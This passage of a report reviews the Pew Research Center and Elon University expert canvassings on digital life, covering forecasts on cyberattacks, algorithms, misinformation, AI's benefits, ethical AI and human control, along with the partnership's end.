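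The NotPetya attack of June 2017 came closest to meeting the definition. Russian military intelligence planted the destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, which was short of "tens of billions" and spread over many countries. No cyberattack by the end of 2025 is known to have killed large numbers of people either, so on a strict reading the majority was wrong.

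They look more accurate if the losses from countless separate crimes are counted together. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024 alone, so the total did reach tens of billions within a few years. Jeremy Epstein of the research institute SRI International had expected similar damage, in the billions but building up slowly enough for people to accept it as another cost. Espionage is harder to assess, because it may harm national security a great deal but nobody can put a reliable price on it. In a breach discovered in 2015, for example, hackers stole the personnel and background-check records of more than 21 million people from the US government.

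Some of the 61% who answered "yes" may not have expected a major attack to cause widespread harm to a nation's security. Dave Kissoondoyal, a chief executive who was among them, said he "would not say" this would have happened, only that "the risks will be there".

### 2016: algorithms

The 2014 questions were largely about what might break, block or speed up the network. In the seventh canvassing, from July 1 to August 12, 2016, the organisers asked more about how the network affected people when it worked as its owners intended. The organisers chose the topics, so the change mainly reflects their own concerns. But some respondents had already raised one of these concerns in 2014, when they warned that algorithms meant to reduce information overload would hold back useful content.

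For *Code-Dependent*, published in February 2017, Pew Research Center asked whether the net effect of algorithms on individuals and society over the next decade would be positive or negative. An algorithm is a set of instructions for completing a task. The question mentioned banks, health care providers, retailers and governments among the institutions where algorithms would have more influence. Of 1,302 respondents, 38% thought the positives would outweigh the negatives, 37% thought the reverse, and 25% expected an even balance. Nearly all who explained their choice named some harm, whichever answer they had picked, and they largely agreed that algorithms would keep spreading.

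Respondents disagreed sharply about lending. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council expected banks with more data to stop relying on race, social background and postal codes, and so to lend to more people. Justin Reich, who had also written about jobs in 2014, expected algorithms to penalise applicants for characteristics so closely correlated with race that the effect would be the same as penalising them for race itself. Reich's argument is stronger, because removing race from the data does not remove other information that predicts it. Downes could still be right that more people would get loans overall, even if some groups remained at a disadvantage.

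The writer Cory Doctorow objected to the answer options and argued that an algorithm's effect depends on whether anyone checks its results and has a reason to correct them. Amazon, he wrote, predicts how a change will affect sales, compares the prediction with actual sales and corrects its model. Contractors who supplied American courts with predictions of reoffending did not check whether those predictions came true, so they could make terrible predictions without consequences for themselves.

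Respondents also disagreed about who was in control. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft said that people create and adjust algorithms, but worried about harms that nobody intended or noticed. Marc Rotenberg, who in 2006 had warned of losing control over surveillance systems, said that "power and authority are moving from people to machines", because even developers and operators did not fully understand how some systems reached their results. One anonymous respondent feared that institutions would excuse biased decisions by saying that the computer had made them, much as Leigh Estabrook's airline agent did in 2006.

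Pew Research Center also found that some respondents feared unemployment and deeper social and political divisions. The proposed remedies included outside oversight, public education about algorithms and a label listing a product's algorithmic assumptions, like the nutrition label on food. Other respondents thought algorithms were too complicated ever to be transparent.

The decade in the question ended in the summer of 2026, but no one can say which side was right, because no one can add up every benefit and harm of algorithms. The answer also depends on the years considered. In Elon University's *Code-Dependent*, Jamais Cascio predicted a negative effect in the 2010s and a positive one in the 2020s, and the question covered parts of both decades.

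The questions on online discussion and on trust produced no majority either. Elon University's *Digital Life in 2026* reports that 39% expected harassment, trolling and distrust to shape online discussion more than before, 42% expected no major change and 19% expected an improvement. Most of the 42% were already unhappy with online discussion, so their answer was not optimistic. On the trust question, 48% expected trust in online interactions, including shopping and work, to grow, 28% expected no change and 24% expected a decline.

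A clear majority of respondents agreed on each of the remaining two questions. About 70% thought new programmes could successfully train large numbers of workers for future jobs. Asked about connected devices, 85% expected most people to move further into connected life despite the danger of hacking, and 15% expected significant numbers to disconnect.

### 2017: misinformation

The eighth canvassing, in the summer of 2017, followed the British vote to leave the European Union and the election of Donald Trump. It asked whether changes designed to reduce lies and misinformation would improve the online information environment over the next ten years. Pew Research Center reports that 51% of 1,116 respondents said no and 49% said yes. The "no" option covered both stagnation and decline, so some who chose it may have expected no change.

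Pessimists mostly blamed human nature. Bob Frankston, a software pioneer, wrote, "I always thought that 'Mein Kampf' could be countered with enough information." He now believed that people look for confirmation of their biases. Richard Lachmann, a sociologist, expected companies to develop systems that flag unreliable content but doubted that many Americans would heed the warnings. Others argued that the political and business leaders best placed to fix the problem profited from it. They also argued that AI would help people produce and spread manipulative stories instantly.

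Optimists hoped for better filters, "trust ratings" for sources, and crowdsourced checks on false claims. Tom Rosenstiel, director of the American Press Institute, thought that deceivers would adapt to any of these measures. He compared misinformation to crime, which societies must keep monitoring and can never permanently fix. Some respondents wanted public money for journalism and more teaching of information literacy because they thought technology alone could not solve the problem.

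The ten years end in mid-2027, but part of the optimists' forecast has already come true. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on crowdsourced notes from users, which may or may not reduce misinformation.

In 2014, respondents feared that governments and companies would filter too much, but three years later many hoped that companies would filter more. Some of the pessimists still worried about excessive filtering, and warned that the most effective technical remedies would probably restrict free speech and end anonymity online.

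## AI at the centre of the questions, 2018 to 2023, and the end of the partnership

Pew and Elon had asked experts about AI and jobs in 2014 and about algorithms in 2016. In the summer of 2018, they asked for the first time whether AI would leave most people better off. Over the next five years they published three more reports centred on AI, and then the partnership ended.

### 2018: would most people be better off?

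*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reported what 979 people expected by 2030. Given a choice of two answers, 63% said that AI would empower people and leave most of them better off most of the time, and 37% said that it would reduce "human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off. Agency is a person's ability to make and act on their own choices.

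Neither option suited a respondent who expected mass unemployment but no loss of autonomy, and the negative option also covered people who expected life to stay about the same. Elon University reports that 92% of respondents expressed some concern, for example about jobs, surveillance or human agency. If this figure and the share of optimists have the same base, at least 55% of respondents were both hopeful and worried, which is nearly nine in ten of the optimists.

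Many of the hopes were about health care, such as better diagnosis and help for older people. Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, thought people would more likely than not use AI to make the world better. He wrote that it could virtually eliminate global poverty but could also concentrate wealth and produce worse weapons. Greg Shannon, a computer security scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the good effects to appear to outnumber the bad by four to one, but put the long-term ratio at two to one.

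Andrew McLaughlin of Yale, a former White House technology official, also expected the benefits to come first. He thought the harms, such as hidden discrimination in insurance and hiring, could take decades to recognise. If he is right, 2030 is too early to judge AI's overall effect, even if the 63% prove correct about that year.

The fears were mostly about control. Michael Roberts, the first president of ICANN, pointed out that a digital assistant needs more information about its user to be more helpful, and that people had so far chosen convenience over privacy. Marina Gorbis, who ran the Institute for the Future, thought people would have to become more standardised to fit the systems around them.

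In an unusually specific answer, Judith Donath predicted that by 2030 bots would help children with homework, run meetings and act as confidants, and that programs would compose many of people's messages. She warned that these friendly companions would really serve whoever controlled them, mainly sellers and politicians. By 2025, chatbots were already drafting messages, helping with homework and giving personal advice, though robots that people take for thinking, feeling beings remained rare.

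### 2020: ethical AI

Two years later the organisers asked whether, by 2030, most AI systems in use would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". In *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*, Rainie, Anderson and Vogels (2021) reported that 68% of 602 respondents said no and 32% said yes.

This was a demanding test. A program that predicts how much milk a supermarket will sell may harm nobody, but it would fail the test because its main purpose is to make money for the supermarket. The 68% of experts who answered "no" could therefore still have expected most AI to be harmless or useful.

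Pessimists argued that companies wanted profit and governments wanted control, that nobody agreed on what "ethical" meant, and that competition between the United States and China would matter more than ethics. Optimists saw agreement forming around principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. They also expected markets and courts to drive out the worst systems.

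Jamais Cascio doubted that ethical rules would apply to most uses of AI. He expected developers to build them into systems that deal directly with people, and mainly for clear-cut cases. A share-trading program, he wrote, would not take into account the ethical consequences of its purchases. Even when systems deal directly with people, some cases have no good answer, such as whether a care system should lie to a patient with memory loss or tell them again that their spouse has died.

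Marcel Fafchamps, an economist at Stanford, defended AI against some of the blame for discrimination in bail and sentencing, arguing that algorithms reproduce discrimination that already existed. He added that judges often give first offenders a second chance even when an algorithm predicts that they will reoffend. If the law sends large numbers of poor young men to prison, an algorithm will apply it without a judge's small adjustments, and he blamed the justice system for the result. His argument is only partly convincing, because even if voters are responsible for a harsh law, whoever replaces the judge with an algorithm is responsible for removing the second chance.

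Mike Godwin, a former lawyer for the Wikimedia Foundation, predicted that governments would act slowly and that some public abuse of AI would then provoke either blunt bans or, more likely, a patchwork of limits on particular uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines both responses, banning a few practices and setting stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, though no single scandal led to it.

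Pew Research Center also asked how likely quantum computing was to help create ethical AI by 2030. Of 551 respondents, 49% said this was very or somewhat likely and 51% said it was somewhat or very unlikely. The near-even split may reflect guesswork, because more computing power does not determine what an AI system ought to do.

### 2022: who would be in control?

For *The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center asked whether, by 2035, AI-powered systems would be designed to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes. The canvassing closed on August 8, 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents took their examples from search engines, voice assistants, streaming recommendations and subscriptions that renew automatically.

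Many on the "no" side thought the owners of these systems had little reason to give up control. Christopher Savage, a specialist in law and regulation, accepted that a good system could help people decide in their own interest, but he expected most systems to come from organisations that wanted to steer those decisions. Alejandro Pisanty, who had been cautious about mobile access in 2006, expected companies and governments to share control and fight over it, leaving citizens very little influence.

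Others thought users would give up control. Paul Jones of the University of North Carolina wrote that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't. Heather Roff, who studies military technology, wrote that people are lazy about supervising automated systems and trust them too much. Pew, however, asked whether systems would be designed to allow human control. A system with an override that nobody uses still allows it, so someone who agreed with Jones could reasonably have answered "yes".

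On the "yes" side, Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that people would be able to override most automated decisions. He also thought a company could not sell a system that failed to improve people's lives, because people would not use it. That is plausible for products people choose for themselves, but much less so for software an employer buys to screen job applicants, who cannot choose another system without giving up the job.

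Sam Lehman-Wilzig of Bar-Ilan University in Israel gave an answer that fitted neither option. He expected competing companies to tailor AI assistants to each user's values, while people happily left public policy to AI. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the real issue in 2035 would be "which humans are in control" and whether anyone held them accountable.

Marc Rotenberg had warned in 2006 about losing control of surveillance systems and in 2016 about power moving from people to machines, but in 2022 he was among the optimists. He predicted that new laws would set high standards for human oversight within a decade, and that systems that failed to meet them would be shut down. He led the Center for AI and Digital Policy by then, so he was also predicting what he wanted to happen. The AI Act does require human oversight of high-risk systems, but the shutdowns he predicted are harder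 to achieve than the legislation.

### 2023: hopes and fears for 2035

The last joint canvassing opened on December 27, 2022, four weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center published the results in *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes* (2023). Of 305 respondents, 42% were equally excited and concerned about the changes they expected by 2035, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited. The respondents included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

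The organisers asked for the best and the most harmful changes in "digital technology and humans' use of digital systems", according to the full questions printed by Pew Research Center. They did not ask about AI, which reached the report's title because many respondents wrote about it and the editors chose to emphasise it. The editors also compared some respondents' fears to the May 2023 statement in which AI specialists and technology leaders warned of a "risk of extinction". The canvassing had closed three months before that statement appeared.

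Respondents hoped for new drugs, personalised medicine and better education. They feared job losses, mass surveillance, convincing fakes and digital systems so important that no one could avoid them. Aymar Jean Christian of Northwestern University hoped that decentralised platforms would give users more control, but he worried that companies would automate creative work with systems trained on the unpaid or underpaid work of artists and journalists.

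Anderson told Fortune (2023) that in 20 years of collecting experts' thoughts, "their fears have never before been so profound". She added that 79% had concerns, counting both the 37% who were more concerned than excited and the 42% who were equally excited and concerned. Adding the same 42% to the 18% who were more excited than concerned gives 60% who were at least as excited as concerned. Anderson had read more of these answers than almost anyone, and she may well be right, but the organisers had asked everyone for "harmful or menacing" changes, which invites frightening answers. To test her impression, someone would have to classify the written answers from all the rounds by the same criteria.

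Rainie was less pessimistic in *As AI spreads*, an Elon University news release. He said that things would "break bad" unless people took smart steps now, but that the experts could also identify "unambiguous progress" in key parts of life.

### The other canvassings

AI's rise in the series was uneven because the organisers kept returning to other subjects. In the winter of 2017–18 they asked whether digital life would help or harm people's well-being over the next decade. Pew Research Center reports that 47% of respondents expected more help than harm, and 32% expected the reverse. The 2018 canvassing also included a question about the next 50 years, to mark the 50th anniversary of the first connection on the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. In *Experts Optimistic About the Next 50 Years of Digital Life*, Stansberry, Anderson and Rainie report that 72% expected life to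 change for the better.

A year later, 49% of respondents thought technology would mostly weaken democracy by 2030 and 33% thought it would strengthen it, according to Elon University's *Survey XI 2020 + Analysis*. In the same canvassing, 84% expected significant social and civic innovation, meaning new laws, tools, norms and groups to deal with the problems of the digital age. These views are compatible, since people often invent remedies because the damage is serious, but each result alone would give a very different impression of the respondents' mood.

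In 2020 the organisers asked about life after the pandemic. 47% of respondents expected daily life in 2025 to be worse for most people and 39% expected it to be better, although Elon University says that most expected it to be worse. Respondents also foresaw a "tele-everything" world. That forecast held up fairly well, at least for work. In 2025 Americans worked from home on roughly a quarter of paid workdays, several times the share in 2019. It is harder to say whether life was worse. Global life expectancy had recovered, but prices in many countries were much higher.

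The next two canvassings were about social media and virtual worlds. In 2021, 61% of respondents hoped or expected that digital spaces would change by 2035 in ways that significantly served the public good. In early 2022, a few months after Facebook renamed itself Meta, 54% expected the metaverse to be a well-functioning part of daily life for at least half a billion people by 2040.

### Counting the questions about AI

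The table counts questions whose stated subject was AI, algorithms or autonomous systems. It leaves out passing mentions and requests to explain an answer. The list of topics comes from Elon University.

| Canvassing | Asked in | AI questions | Subject of the AI questions, or examples of other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2004 | 0 | Attacks on the network, voting, politics |
| II | 2005–06 | 1 | Autonomous technology |
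| III | 2007–08 | 0 | Mobile phones, tolerance |
| IV | 2009–10 | 0 | Google and intelligence, institutions |
| V | 2011 | 0 | Big data, corporate responsibility |
| VI | 2013–14 | 1 | AI, robots and jobs |
| VII | 2016 | 1 | Algorithms |
| VIII | 2017 | 0 | Misinformation |
| IX | 2017–18 | 0 | Well-being |
| X | 2018 | 1 | AI and whether people will be better off |
| XI | 2019 | 0 | Democracy, civic innovation |
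| XII | 2020 | 2 | Ethical AI; quantum computing and ethical AI |
| XIII | 2021 | 0 | Digital spaces |
| XIV | 2022 | 0 | The metaverse |
| XV | 2022 | 1 | Control over decisions |
| XVI | 2022–23 | 0 | Best and worst changes in digital life |

AI's share of the forecasting questions rose from about 5% in the first eight canvassings (three of about 60) to about a quarter in the last eight (four of roughly 15), mostly because the questionnaires became shorter. The organisers did not turn to AI more often, as it was the subject of a question in three canvassings in each period.

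A looser rule would strengthen this conclusion because it might include two more questions from the first half of the series: the 2011 question on big data, which covered analysis by machines, and the 2017 question on misinformation, which mentioned bots.

Asking more about AI also doesn't mean being more pessimistic about it. The hopeful answer to the main AI question drew 63% in 2018, 32% in 2020 and 44% in 2022. Changes in the questions and respondents explain these figures more simply than a collapse in the experts' mood within two years and a partial recovery just as AI was advancing quickly. The circumstances changed too. Rainie and colleagues pointed out that people answered the 2020 question during the pandemic, before any vaccine had been approved.

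### The end of the partnership

Rainie left Pew in 2023, after 24 years in charge of its research on the internet and technology, and became director of the centre at Elon. According to the centre, Anderson, who had run it until then, became its senior researcher and continued to co-write its reports. Elon announced the centre's new name, the Imagining the Digital Future Center, on February 29, 2024. The centre states in its history that Pew "is no longer partnering with Elon" on canvassing experts about digital life. It gives no reason, but Rainie had been the main link between the two institutions since 2000.

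Elon continued with the same method. It released its first study without Pew, on the impact of AI by 2040, on the day it unveiled the centre's new name. Experts said people would have to rethink what it means to be human and reinvent or replace major institutions. The centre also began polling the American public on the same topics. In the first poll, people worried most about privacy, jobs, relationships and basic rights. In *Being Human in 2035*, Anderson and Rainie (2025) found that many experts were concerned about AI's effects on empathy, complex thinking and sense of purpose. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reported calls for radical change across institutions to help people cope with AI.

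Pew Research Center (2025) chose its experts differently, from among authors and presenters at AI conferences. It compared 1,013 of these experts in the United States with 5,410 American adults. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also much more optimistic than the respondents to the last joint canvassing, in 2023. Of Pew's experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, whereas only 18% of the 2023 respondents were more excited than concerned about digital change by 2035. Besides answering different questions, the two groups had different backgrounds. Pew's experts worked on AI, while among the 2023 respondents who gave their main area of interest, 37% were professors or teachers, 18% were futurists or consultants, and only 6.5% were technology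 developers or administrators.
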